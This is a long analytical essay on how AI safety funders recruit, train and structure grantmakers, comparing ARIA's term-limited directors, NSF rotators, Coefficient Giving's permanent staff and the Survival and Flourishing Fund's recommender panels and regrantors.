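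Researchers who become programme managers may also struggle to stop investigating a proposal. Good researchers often succeed because they keep going until they understand something, but a programme manager who does this with every proposal will make very few grants.

Researchers with strong views may also steer too hard. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* points out that grantmakers destroy value when they give projects bad directions, or when grantees defer to them more than the grantmakers want. Researchers used to blunt arguments with colleagues have to learn that applicants who need the money may treat a passing remark as a condition. The post also argues that finding or creating excellent projects is usually a better use of time than steering good ones. Mendel's best-known success is compatible with this view because, although it involved steering, it turned a small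 request into something new.

### Where programme managers come from

Some programme managers come straight from university. Luke Muehlhauser's four examples are good evidence that this can work, but a commenter under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford, so the route may be open to fewer people than the examples suggest. People who take this route don't always plan to become grantmakers. Hazell says he applied partly because it was the only AI safety job available to him at the time and he was running out of savings. Hiring graduates takes relatively little away from research, because most of them aren't yet productive researchers. The main drawback is the time managers spend training them.

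Mid-career researchers bring a network and experience of failed projects, which graduates usually lack. They also give up the most when they become programme managers, particularly if they like working alone. A funder can make the move easier by pairing them with a generalist, as Mendel's team does.

Founders of field-building organisations have a different advantage because they have already chosen people and seen how they turned out. Nora Ammann, for example, co-founded PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, before joining ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, where she was later promoted. But good founders are scarce too. Hazell suspects that founding very ambitious organisations is even more neglected than grantmaking, and thinks the choice may be close for people who could do either at a senior level.

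Experienced grantmakers from other fields could learn about AI safety on the job. Supporters argue that they already know how to assess proposals and manage a portfolio of grants, so they need only the context and can be trained faster than someone starting from nothing. The main objection is that active grantmaking requires knowing the subject well enough to see what is missing. Both points seem right, so these grantmakers would probably do best to start with renewals and the organisational side of large grants, working alongside a specialist, and could take on active grantmaking after a year or two.

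ARIA recruits from a wider range of backgrounds than most philanthropic funders. Alex Obadia, a programme director listed on ARIA's *Our team* page, is an entrepreneur and investor who co-founded the software company Flashbots and has an interest in quantum cryptography. Recruiting widely is easier for ARIA because each director designs a programme around their own expertise, whereas a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving joins a team with an existing strategy.

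Specialists from neighbouring subjects may not know whether a funder wants them. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post considered themselves qualified to make grants for work on enhancing human intelligence, which they said many AI safety leaders see as an important second or third priority. They asked a couple of people at Coefficient Giving whether it was worth applying, got no reply, and concluded that applying would probably waste their time. Coefficient Giving may not want to fund that area. But if its teams neglect some subjects because nobody on staff knows them well, as Mendel's colleague believes, a published list of the specialists they lack would help.

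80,000 Hours also recommends starting as a research or executive assistant to a grantmaker. An assistant sees how the funder makes decisions, and the funder can observe the assistant for much longer than a hiring round allows.

### Can people train for the job?

Very little training exists specifically for AI safety grantmakers. The closest thing may be the Astra Fellowship, run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, the current fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and pays $8,400 a month. Fellows work full-time on a project and meet their mentor every week. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page lists Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, as a mentor. Some past projects have been linked to grantmaking, but most fellows do research.

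Over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. This figure doesn't show how many became grantmakers, and many fellows would probably have found jobs in the field anyway. The fellowship may be most useful to funders as a long work test. Five months of full-time work is roughly 800 hours, over 100 times as long as Coefficient Giving's test, although a mentor sees only part of it. The MATS placement with Mendel's team offers a similar test on the technical side.

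Some people who hope to expand the profession have proposed a fellowship just for grantmaking. Fellows would read a funder's internal documents, help mentors with everyday work and learn to write requests for proposals. Supporters argue that aspiring policy researchers can learn from thousands of published papers, while grantmakers' reasoning is mostly in private documents. They also complain that funders have put the same people through work trials for years, and that these trials test people's judgement but do little to improve it.

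The fellowship's biggest demand would be on mentors' time, but this looks manageable. If a mentor spends five hours a week with each fellow for 20 weeks, and one fellow in three becomes a grantmaker who wouldn't otherwise have become one, each new grantmaker takes 300 hours of mentoring. That is enough time to make about 8 to 15 passive grants, at the 20 to 40 hours per grant assumed earlier, and a new grantmaker could make that many in a few months. If only one fellow in 20 succeeded, each new grantmaker would take 2,000 hours, and the funder would do better to spend the time on its ordinary hiring rounds.

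BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety, may soon offer a cheaper option, a course called AI Safety Grantmaking Fundamentals. A commenter under *What's wrong with grantmaking* is developing the course and recruiting grantmakers to help with the curriculum. A course can reach many more people than a fellowship, but it can't easily use confidential examples. BlueDot also runs an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco, with the next round in February and March 2027. BlueDot covers flights, housing and food, and on its *Programs* page it promises "Years of AI safety context in eight weeks". That sounds optimistic, but even some of that context would help an experienced grantmaker from another field. An AI safety researcher could learn general philanthropic skills from Ambitious Impact's Impactful Philanthropy programme.

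Public funders have paid to train programme managers after hiring them. ARIA's *Contracts placed over £25,000* (2023) lists a six-month contract, worth up to £170,434 before VAT, for mentoring programme directors and producing support materials. ARIA signed it with PARPA Inc, a nonprofit research laboratory better known as Speculative Technologies, in September 2023, a month before recruiting its first programme directors. By the end of March 2024, ARIA had reported one payment to PARPA, of £35,339 including VAT, but it lists only payments above £25,000 and may have made smaller ones.

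For a group of eight directors, the full contract would come to about £21,000 each, or around 15% of a £140,000 salary. If the mentoring made a director's £50 million programme even 0.1% more valuable, it would pay for itself. But there seems to be no public evaluation, so it's hard to tell whether ARIA's directors learned much from it.

Speculative Technologies also trains people before they become programme managers, through its Brains accelerator for scientists who want to lead research programmes too large for one university laboratory and too far from a product for a start-up. They learn to design a programme, manage scientific teams and pitch to funders or employers. About 100 people apply each year. The first two cohorts, in early 2024 and 2025, started with 16 people each, and 11 finished the first and 15 the second.

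Speculative Technologies considers the accelerator a success, but its success really depends on how many fellows lead a research programme two years after finishing. The first cohort reached that point only in spring 2026, and the second will reach it in 2027. About five in six applicants are rejected, and those accepted were presumably the most promising, so even a good result would be hard to interpret. The organisation has kept the rejected applicants' CVs and proposals, so it could at least roughly compare them with the fellows. Brains trains people to run their own coordinated programmes, which is closer to ARIA's model than to a post on Mendel's team.

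### What does research lose?

When a good researcher becomes a programme manager, a research project loses them. Mendel's colleague is sure that his move was worth it, but a rough calculation shows what determines whether such moves are worthwhile in general.

Suppose a programme manager awards $30 million a year and a researcher costs $300,000 a year to support, so the grants pay for 100 researchers. If hiring the manager makes the grants 5% more valuable, the gain equals the work of five average researchers. The move is worthwhile unless the manager's own research was worth more than that of five average researchers. If only a third of the money depends on the manager, the threshold falls to fewer than two.

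Few researchers are worth five average ones, but those a funder most wants to hire may be. Someone who starts a research agenda that dozens of others take up, or who trains a new researcher every few months, could easily be worth more than five. Before hiring such a researcher, the funder should want strong evidence that its grants would improve by much more than 5%. Many of the people the critic of Coefficient Giving recommended as grantmakers don't want to leave their research anyway.

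The calculation also ignores that the employer may replace the researcher. If it can quickly hire someone nearly as good, research loses only the difference between the two people's work. Such a hire is more likely for junior posts, which attract many applicants, than for posts leading a team. A researcher who leaves a frontier laboratory may also have been working on problems that the company would pay someone else to solve.

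A programme manager's technical judgement may get worse with time away from research. Reading papers and talking to researchers helps, but AI research changes quickly, and someone who stopped doing experiments in 2024 has no first-hand experience of many problems that researchers face in 2026. Returning to research isn't easy, because a former programme manager may have to explain several years without publications. A funder could let technical staff spend a day a week on their own research. The funder would lose up to a fifth of their grantmaking work, but might recruit people who would otherwise refuse to join.

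Funders can also limit the damage by looking for researchers whose talents suit grantmaking better than research. Many research groups have someone who reads widely, improves other people's projects and knows who should talk to whom, but who finishes few papers of their own. Funders should welcome applications from these people, even though university hiring committees would probably pass them over.

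## Should the post be term-limited or permanent?

A researcher who would never leave research permanently might still agree to run a funding programme for three years. ARIA typically appoints programme directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension, and each designs a programme of around £50 million. Coefficient Giving's technical posts, by contrast, have no end date.

ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that a deadline creates urgency, pushes directors to cut projects that aren't working and keeps new people and ideas coming in. Directors return to their fields afterwards, so taking the job needn't end a research career. Permanent managers, on the other hand, remember what past grants achieved and know things about grantees that nobody writes down, and a new person doesn't have to learn the job every few years. Nobody seems to have compared the grants that the two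 designs produce, so the evidence for most of these claims is indirect.

### Does a deadline make managers more decisive?

Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, served a fixed term at DARPA, the US defence research agency. She says a time limit "accelerates your ambition and forces you to be decisive". Her experience is some evidence for term limits, but the people who end up running such agencies are usually those who thrived in term-limited posts.

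ARIA doesn't seem to think term limits are enough. In its 2025–26 accounts, it added "Portfolio management too passive" to its top three strategic risks and listed annual programme reviews as a remedy.

Directors also have less time to be decisive than their three-year terms suggest. ARIA recruited its first group in October 2023, but it spent only £16.5 million on research and development in the year to March 2025, and £128.5 million the year after. So the first directors were about halfway through their terms before most of the spending began. Directors can't stop projects that haven't begun, and they may already be looking for their next job by the time the first results arrive.

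Fixed terms may add less urgency in AI safety than in other fields, because a grantmaker who expects very powerful AI within a few years already has reason to hurry. A manager's power to stop a project depends on the funding agreement. ARIA's directors can cut projects and move the money at short notice, while a manager at Coefficient Giving, even on a three-year contract, would mostly have to wait until a grant runs out and then decline to renew it.

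Turnover probably does improve decisions about renewing grants. Turning down a committed applicant is hard, and it must be harder after five years of regular calls. A successor with no history with the grantee can judge the results more impartially. But a funder could get much of this benefit by swapping grantees between its permanent managers every few years.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

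ARIA's best-documented decision to stop something involved Safeguarded AI, its £59 million AI safety programme. David "davidad" Dalrymple designed the programme around the idea that mathematical proofs could guarantee that AI systems behave reliably. It had three parts: software tools for building and checking proofs, specialised AI systems that could use those tools, and demonstrations in areas such as energy grids and supply chains. ARIA planned to give a team an £18 million grant to work on these AI systems.

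By late 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple had lost confidence in that part of the plan. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the grant would have paid for.

Dalrymple describes what happened next in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He told Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, then ARIA's chief technology officer, that they would more likely than not select nobody. It hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the process so close to the deadline. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, approved the decision on a call.

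This is good evidence that ARIA can change its plans quickly, but weak evidence that fixed terms are the reason. Dalrymple was about two years into his term and had expected to see the selection through. Rowstron, who suggested stopping, had an open-ended appointment. The end date seems to have mattered less than having a colleague willing to question the plan and a chief executive who could approve the change in one conversation. A funder with permanent staff could have both.

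The decision also hurt the applicants, who had presumably done most of the work on their bids. Anyone considering a future ARIA call now has to allow for the chance that it will be cancelled. The decision still seems justified if the alternative was to spend £18 million on something the director no longer believed in, though nobody will find out what the winning team would have built.

ARIA changed the programme again in 2026. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second call for demonstrations in physical infrastructure, let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few of them. It shifted its focus to cybersecurity and now funds eight projects, worth £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

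### The handover to Nora Ammann

Ammann replaced Dalrymple as the programme's director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser, sometime between that November interview and 30 April 2026, when ARIA described the change as recent. ARIA doesn't appear to have published the exact date. It says Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years, but two and a half is probably closer, since ARIA recruited its first directors in October 2023.

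ARIA presents the handover as an example of its term-limited model. But it also says Dalrymple decided to change roles, apparently before his three years were up and without using the possible extension. So we can learn little from this case about what happens when a term runs out and the director wants to stay.

The change appears to have gone smoothly. ARIA told the teams building the software tools that their contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it formally began and, according to ARIA, had effectively been running it alongside Dalrymple. She already knew the researchers and the technical arguments, which an outsider might have needed a year or so to learn.

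Her appointment wasn't the only reason for the continuity, though. Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser, and the contracts with the toolmakers were already in place. The move into cybersecurity also fitted his plans, because in November he had already named a firewall with mathematically proven security as his leading idea for a demonstration. Fisher, who took over from Gur in February 2026, had run a DARPA programme on this kind of software, so she was unlikely to object. Choosing an inside successor probably explains most of the continuity in relationships and technical knowledge, but we'd learn more from a case where the director leaves ARIA completely and an outsider takes over.

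Work on another ARIA programme, Collective Flourishing, has stopped while its director, Nicole Wheeler, is on extended leave, with no deputy ready to step in. She was still designing the programme, which aims to help institutions and communities make complex decisions, so the pause probably does less damage than it would have done to Safeguarded AI. Even so, ARIA chose to wait for her, which suggests that it considers its directors hard to replace.

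### How long do programme managers stay?

Staff turnover at ARIA rose from 7.5% in 2024–25 to 17.3% in 2025–26. That is roughly 12 departures from an average of 71 full-time equivalent staff, compared with about three the year before. The figure covers all staff and includes fixed-term contracts and secondments that ended. None of the first directors had served three years by March 2026, so the end of their terms can't explain the rise. But ARIA had 30 fixed-term staff by then, up from 13 a year earlier, and turnover will probably stay high as their contracts run out.

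ARIA also listed "Key personnel changes and business continuity" among its top three operational risks for the first time. Its chief executive and finance chief had both left that year, so the concern extends beyond programme directors. ARIA has responded by writing role descriptions and process maps for its critical teams and by signing agreements with suppliers of temporary staff. These measures will help newcomers with routine tasks such as processing payments, but a new director will still have to learn which research groups tend to hide their problems.

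Philanthropic funders don't appear to publish figures on how long their programme managers stay. Hazell left his permanent post after two and a half years, less than one ARIA term, but he went to another funder, so his experience stayed in the field. His case shows that a permanent contract doesn't guarantee long service, though one departure isn't enough to estimate the average stay.

The share of managers who leave each year would be a more useful measure of how long managers stay than a list of staff and their start dates. If 20% leave each year, they stay for five years on average, and if 40% leave, they stay for two and a half. The list would be misleading because these teams are growing so fast. If a team grows by 30% a year, roughly the recent rate for Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk teams, half of its members will have joined within the past 2.6 years even if nobody leaves.

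The US ARPA agencies usually appoint programme managers for three to five years, but here too the data don't show how many leave early, win extensions or come back. Fisher, for example, worked at DARPA twice, first as a programme manager and later as the head of one of its offices.

Actual length of service matters because every change of manager wastes some time. Suppose that a new manager is half as effective as normal for the first year, and that a departing one is three-quarters as effective for the last six months, when it makes little sense to start anything ambitious. The funder then loses the equivalent of seven and a half months' work per manager, however long each one stays. The table shows what share of a fully effective manager's work the funder gets, with and without a six-month vacancy between managers.

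| Average stay | Successor starts at once | Post empty for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 75% | 63% |
| 3 years | 79% | 68% |
| 5 years | 88% | 80% |
| 10 years | 94% | 89% |

Fixed terms make it easier to avoid a gap between programme managers, because the funder knows in advance when the post will fall vacant. ARIA planned to open applications in August 2026 for directors who would start in May 2027. A permanent employee may give only a few weeks' notice, which is far less time than a hiring round takes.

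On these assumptions, a funder with planned three-year terms does about as well (79%) as one whose permanent staff stay for five years and leave six-month gaps (80%). Permanent posts are clearly better only if people stay much longer than that, or if the job takes longer to learn. If new managers need two years to become fully effective, the figures fall to 63% for three-year terms and 70% for permanent posts. These are guesses about a job that nobody has measured, but they suggest Coefficient Giving should find out how long its people stay before it counts permanence as an advantage.

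### Do temporary managers bring new ideas?

The best evidence comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which has borrowed academics to work as programme managers since 1970. These "rotators" made up roughly 30% of its programme officers, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015). Most stay one or two years, with a maximum of four, and they do the same job as permanent staff.

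Lampraki, Kolympiris and colleagues (2023), in *The new needs friends*, compared the proposals that rotators and permanent staff selected. They combined 37 interviews with data on rotators who, according to Personnel Today, served between 2000 and 2012. NSF assigns proposals by subject, not novelty, and one rotator said that colleagues split them in an "arbitrary way", so the comparison is close to a natural experiment. Rotators selected more novel proposals and influenced the permanent staff around them to do the same. Linus Dahlander, one of the researchers, suggests in ESMT Berlin's *Seconded employees provide more novel and innovative ideas, finds new research* that this influence can last after the rotator leaves.

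The study supports ARIA's claim that turnover brings in new ideas, but the fixed term may not be the reason. The rotators were active researchers, while only a handful of the permanent staff had published since joining NSF. A permanent grantmaker who left research last year has more in common with a rotator than with an official who stopped publishing long ago. A funder might get the same benefit by hiring permanent staff straight from research and giving them time to continue it.

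Rotators may also have received more of the proposals in new subfields because they knew those subfields best, which would make them look keener on novelty than they were. And a novel proposal isn't necessarily a good one. Lampraki and colleagues think that rotators' wide networks help them find like-minded reviewers, which would protect unusual ideas from hostile panels whether the ideas were good or bad.

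Temporary staff also cost more. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that academics on loan ("rotators") made up about 12% of NSF's workforce and 17% of its staff costs between 2008 and 2017. They therefore cost about 50% more per person than other staff, although many of the others do more junior work. NSF's inspector general estimated that using rotators instead of permanent employees cost about $6.7 million extra in 2012. NSF had also warned in its staffing plan that continual turnover made it difficult to hand work over smoothly.

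NSF was convinced that mixing rotators with permanent staff was worthwhile. In 2016, its director wanted to put the benefits "front and center", as DARPA did, according to AIP, a physics organisation that covers science policy. Two years later, GAO found that NSF still hadn't fully evaluated its rotator programmes after almost 50 years of using rotators, partly because rotators and permanent staff work so closely together that it is hard to separate their results. NSF agreed to carry out a full evaluation.

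### What does a manager do when the term ends?

Rotators can take a temporary job without much worry because they have a permanent one to return to. Almost all of them go back to their universities, and their colleagues there benefit.

In *Learning by Seconding*, Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein studied 431 academics who had received no NSF money in the five years before the secondment. Some worked in departments where a rotator had returned from NSF, and the rest worked in similar departments without one. Over the next five years, academics without a rotator as a colleague raised about $69,000 from NSF on average, and those with one raised about $138,000 more. The effect was stronger when the rotator had been in the department for longer or worked on similar topics.

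The researchers found no sign that the extra money was due to favouritism. In a sample of grants from 2009, work by rotators' colleagues led to about as many publications and citations as other people's. In interviews, rotators said they had told colleagues what NSF wanted to fund, read their drafts and explained the process. The evidence comes from only 37 departments, because complete career histories were hard to find. It also measures only what a department gains, not whether the rotator was a good grantmaker. Since NSF's budget is limited, much of the extra money would presumably have gone to other applicants otherwise.

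The benefit may be larger for people at the start of their careers. Hoenen and Kolympiris, in *The value of insiders as mentors*, estimated that newly hired assistant professors with a returning rotator in their department raised about $200,000 more than comparable new hires, nearly half of an average first NSF grant. Some of the comparisons were between people with the same PhD supervisor. The advantage came from small and medium-sized grants. It appeared within two years of the rotator's return and then declined, which suggests that inside knowledge of a funder goes out of date quickly.

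AI safety would probably see a similar effect, and it might be less welcome. NSF handles about 40,000 proposals a year, so one well-informed department hardly matters. If a former Coefficient Giving manager joins one of five groups that want money for the same kind of research, the other four are at a serious disadvantage. The funder could ask former managers not to help with applications for two years. It could also publish more of what they know, which would help every applicant.

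A bigger problem is that few employers could hire an AI safety manager after the term ends. Most of the likely ones are current grantees, organisations that hope to become grantees, laboratories or other funders. A manager in the last year of a term may have to decide on a renewal for the organisation they most want to join. NSF bars rotators from handling proposals from colleagues and recent collaborators, but this causes it little disruption because its rotators came from around 400 institutions in the decade to 2014. If ten possible employers received half of an AI safety programme's money, a manager who withdrew from decisions about all of them would have no say over half of the programme's spending.

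Permanent managers have the same conflict, since they leave too, but it is harder to see because nobody knows when they will start looking for work. A funder with fixed terms can at least plan for it, for example by giving a colleague the final say on grant renewals in a manager's last six months. It could also pay managers for six months after they leave, so that they can look for work when they no longer control any money.

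ARIA expects its directors to "return to their fields" when their terms end. That is realistic for an academic biologist, but an AI safety researcher who left a small nonprofit may find their old job gone. For them, a three-year post could be riskier than a permanent one, even though it sounds like less of a commitment.

### Mixed designs

**Overlapping terms** are the easiest to arrange. ARIA's second group of directors started in April 2025, and its third will start in May 2027, about a year before the second group's initial terms end. Newcomers will therefore have experienced colleagues to ask, but ARIA's directors work on very different subjects, so none could easily take over another's programme. A philanthropic team of three technical grantmakers with staggered three-year terms would lose one person a year and keep two who know the same field. It could also give each grantee a second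 contact who joins some of the calls. At five hours a grant and 40 grants a year, that would take 200 hours, or a sixth of the grantmaking time assumed earlier for one person.

**A deputy who takes over** can preserve even more knowledge, as Ammann's case suggests. Agustín Martínez Suñé, the new technical lead on Safeguarded AI, might also take over one day. But a deputy who has worked with the director for years has probably picked up some of the director's mistakes, and ARIA's model is meant to bring in new thinking. One compromise is to let the deputy take over the existing grants while an outsider designs the next programme.

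Permanent support staff can retain some of the knowledge that would otherwise be lost when directors leave. Physics Today's *Stepping into NSF* describes permanent scientists and administrators who train and support new rotators. ARIA has less permanent support. Fewer than half of its staff are permanent, and both operations staff listed for Safeguarded AI work for Pace, an outside contractor.

Written records can partly replace long-serving staff. ARIA uses quarterly reports, and says that 96% of them received a response within 30 working days. Coefficient Giving relies more on calls, so much of what it knows about a grant stays with the person who made the calls. If it moved to short-term posts, it would probably have to ask grantees for more paperwork.

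**Secondment with a right of return** best addresses the fear of having no job afterwards. NSF's rotators remain employees of their universities, and NSF reimburses most of the cost. In 2017 it began asking universities to cover 10% of new rotators' salaries and benefits. Rotators also use an NSF scheme to visit their home institutions, attend conferences and stay involved in their research, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General (2021). Such a scheme would appeal to the researchers who worry most about losing touch, although the inspector general has raised concerns about how the time away affects rotators' work at NSF.

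Universities could second AI safety researchers to funders more easily than nonprofits could. A department can find someone to cover a professor's teaching for two years, but a nonprofit with 20 staff may not be able to spare its best researcher. The seconded manager also couldn't judge proposals from their own employer, and probably shouldn't judge those from its closest competitors. This would rule out many more grants for someone from METR than for a university mathematician.

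A right of return also makes it easier for seconded staff to leave early. *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* (Harvey and Hiar, 2025) reported in April 2025 that a ban on most travel was making some rotators reconsider the job. By February 2026, NSF had lost 35% of its staff in a year (*NSF Plans to Boost Staffing, Halve Grant Solicitations*, Inside Higher Ed, 2026), so the studies of rotators describe a much larger organisation than today's. A funder that relied mainly on seconded staff could lose many of them quickly if working conditions got worse.

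Coefficient Giving could advertise its next technical post as either a permanent job or a three-year one with six months' pay afterwards, and let candidates choose. If most of the strong researchers chose the three-year version, that would suggest that the permanent contract had been putting people like them off. If they all chose the permanent one, the funder would have learned their preference at almost no expense.

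## Can funders borrow expertise instead of hiring it?

Many researchers who would turn down even a three-year post might still give a funder thirty hours a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies on such people, recruiting a temporary panel for each funding round, mainly to advise Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025, twelve recommenders allocated $34.3 million (SFF, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). About $29 million of that went to AI, by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The fund's late 2019 round totalled only $2 million (SFF, *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*).

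Borrowed experts seem to choose reasonably well between applications, but it's much less clear that they can do the active grantmaking that Coefficient Giving wants more of.

### How twelve opinions become one set of grants

For each applicant they evaluate, SFF's recommenders draw a curve, rather than casting a vote, to show how much good the next dollar would do as the grant gets bigger. Suppose a recommender rates the first dollar for project X at 10 and the first dollar for project Y at 6, and both values fall by 1 for every $50,000 the project receives. With $400,000 to spend, the software gives X the first $200,000, at which point X's next dollar is also worth 6. It then splits the rest evenly, so X ends up with $300,000 and Y with $100,000.

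Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. The software calculates the grants that would result, and the recommenders revise their curves as they discuss the applicants. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Recommenders who like the same project share its cost. Oliver Habryka, whose team helped develop SFF's software, launched a similar platform in summer 2026 and explains its rule in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). If one person wants to give a project $100,000 and another $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second person pays the remaining $50,000. Both then have more money left for projects further down their lists.

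The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed its process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, according to a summary of its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. This avoids the main problem with averaging scores, which is that it rejects proposals that one judge loves and another dislikes. In 2025 PIBBSS, the fellowship that Nora Ammann co-founded, got $1,002,000 from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of power, while the six on the Main Track gave it $12,000. SFF also creates an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's curves. This recommender directed about a tenth of the money, including most of the $919,000 that went to FAR AI, a research nonprofit.

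The drawback is that one enthusiastic recommender can get a harmful project funded. If each of twelve recommenders independently had a 5% chance of mistaking a given harmful project for an excellent one, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be 46%. Discussion should reduce this risk, and Tallinn can decline to follow a recommendation, but someone has to notice the problem first.

Tallinn also has to decide whose judgement to trust. SFF expected its Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct $2–4 million each in 2025. The Freedom Track directed $14 million. The Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to help disadvantaged people, directed only $1.8 million. A donor who knows nobody in the field would struggle to make choices like these.

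### The hours behind the grants

SFF asks recommenders for 30 hours of work. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by someone on that year's panel, reports that the required tasks alone took much longer. One task gave the author an hour to rate their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. The author thinks they read no application in full.

SFF's operator replied that recommenders only had to skim the roughly 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, and form opinions on 50. Even if they spent all of the official 30 hours on those 50, they would have 36 minutes for each and no time for meetings. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he has been a recommender four times and has sometimes spent several times the official hours. He still felt very short of time in 2026 and thought the process was clearly breaking down because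 there were so many applications.

If the twelve recommenders in 2025 averaged 100 hours each, they spent 1,200 hours in total, as much as one full-time grantmaker has for making grants under the assumptions used earlier. They moved $34 million, and Luke Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in a year. So the panel may not save any expert time, but it has the advantage of getting that time from people who wouldn't take a full-time grantmaking job.

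Temporary panels also lose knowledge of applicants between rounds. Nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from year to year, and recommenders usually can't see what professional grantmakers know about an organisation. Many had never done the work before. One recommender's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million. The recommender changed some of them after the post's author objected. A recommender who thought he might be the one described said the figures made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticism overall. Applicants wait about five months from the deadline for a decision.

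The author still thinks SFF is clearly worth having, and guesses that its grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

Borrowing expertise also takes organisers' time, which is easy to overlook. In 2023, Habryka's team ran a round called Lightspeed Grants, which paid five evaluators $20,000 each to help distribute about $10 million. He estimates that the round also took his staff around eight months of work.

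His new platform, Lightcone Commons, plans a round every three months and lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. He expects them to need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 hours for each round. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%, though large funders pay less. If the seven evaluators he had confirmed for the first round direct $20 million, they would earn about $57,000 each. That is roughly $800 an hour for 70 hours' work, so pay shouldn't put many researchers off.

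A 5% fee on $20 million is $1 million, enough to pay four full-time grantmakers $250,000 each for a year. The fee also covers legal checks and payments, which a funder would otherwise have to organise itself. The first recommendations are due around 23 October 2026.

### Giving individuals their own budgets

Regrantors can move much faster than a panel because they don't need anyone else's agreement. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, gives budgets to individual regrantors. SFF has a similar group called Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. They approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. An applicant normally needs one of these grants to get into the main round, so the recommenders also have fewer applications to read.

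SFF refills a Speculator's budget when the next round settles the grants. Habryka plans to do the same for the "direct grantors" on his platform. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. People who spot good projects early can therefore keep making grants, and the funder gets a record of their judgement.

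A regrantor's record mostly shows whether they agree with later evaluators, and a regrantor who knows this may avoid projects that the evaluators won't understand. Habryka encourages funders to correct for this by giving more money to grantors whose projects turn out well.

In 2025 Speculators agreed fairly well with the panel, at least on projects the panel liked. They had given seven organisations a total of $590,000 more than the panel later thought those organisations should get, about 9% of the $6.7 million that Speculators had already paid to organisations on the final list. The real disagreement was probably larger, because the list leaves out organisations that received a speculation grant but no later recommendation.

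This approach may suit the smallest projects best, since a full investigation could cost more than the grant. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a $1 million round with Manifund that offers grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and decisions in weeks. Reviewers can also publish their opinions on the site and build a track record that others can check.

### Part-time managers, reviewers and advisers

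The Long-Term Future Fund has used part-time fund managers, who stay from one round to the next and so remember more than a temporary panel would. They are also easier to find than full-time staff, since many qualified people will give a funder ten hours a week but few want to leave their jobs. However, assessing a part-timer's judgement takes as long as assessing a full-timer's. If hiring and vetting take 150 hours, that is 8% of the hours a full-timer works in the first year, but 31% for a part-timer who works 480 hours. Part-timers also seem to leave sooner.

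The fund has begun to pool its work with others. It planned to put about $2 million into the first round of *Lightcone Commons*, which imported some of the fund's recent applications. The fund's head, Caleb Parikh, is one of the evaluators.

Paid outside reviewers require even less commitment. At $150 an hour, three two-hour reviews of each of 100 shortlisted proposals would cost $90,000, well below the salary of one technical grantmaker, and three independent opinions should be more reliable than one. But reviewers see a proposal only after the applicant has finished it, so they can't do much to improve it, and someone still has to decide which reviewer to believe. A commenter under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suggested using more outside reviewers, but conceded that AI specialists who work in the field and are truly independent may be hard to find.

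Funders could also hire experienced grantmakers from other fields and have researchers advise them. The generalist would look after budgets, governance and performance targets, as Jake Mendel's generalist colleagues do on large technical grants. If each investigation takes 40 hours, ten of them technical, a full-time generalist could make 40 grants a year at 30 hours each. One researcher could do the other 400 hours of work in about a day a week.

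A generalist may not know which questions to ask an adviser. For example, a generalist might have approved Jason Gross's original $10,000 request without consulting anyone. The adviser would therefore have to join some early conversations, while the plan can still change. Even then, two advisers may disagree about whether a research agenda makes sense, and the generalist can't easily tell who is right.

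### Can part-timers create new projects?

Muehlhauser's main objection is that, as far as he knows, SFF makes nearly all its grants in response to applications, whereas active grantmaking takes far more time and context. He is also pessimistic about some SFF grantees because of things he knows about them, and wonders whether people with more time would have made the same grants.

The account of the 2026 round partly supports him, since its author also complains that recommenders lack private information. But funders could fix some of this without hiring anyone. After Muehlhauser listed reasons a good organisation might still need money, a commenter suggested telling SFF which reason applied to each applicant. Coefficient Giving would have to protect confidences, but even a short note like "we plan to fund this fully" would help recommenders spend their money elsewhere.

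SFF also sometimes takes the initiative. In 2024 it ran a round just for hardware that could guarantee limits on what people do with AI chips, and expected to distribute $4.1 million. That year it also set up a committee to make grants without applications. Recommenders may invite organisations to apply, and Habryka's evaluators can recommend projects that never applied.

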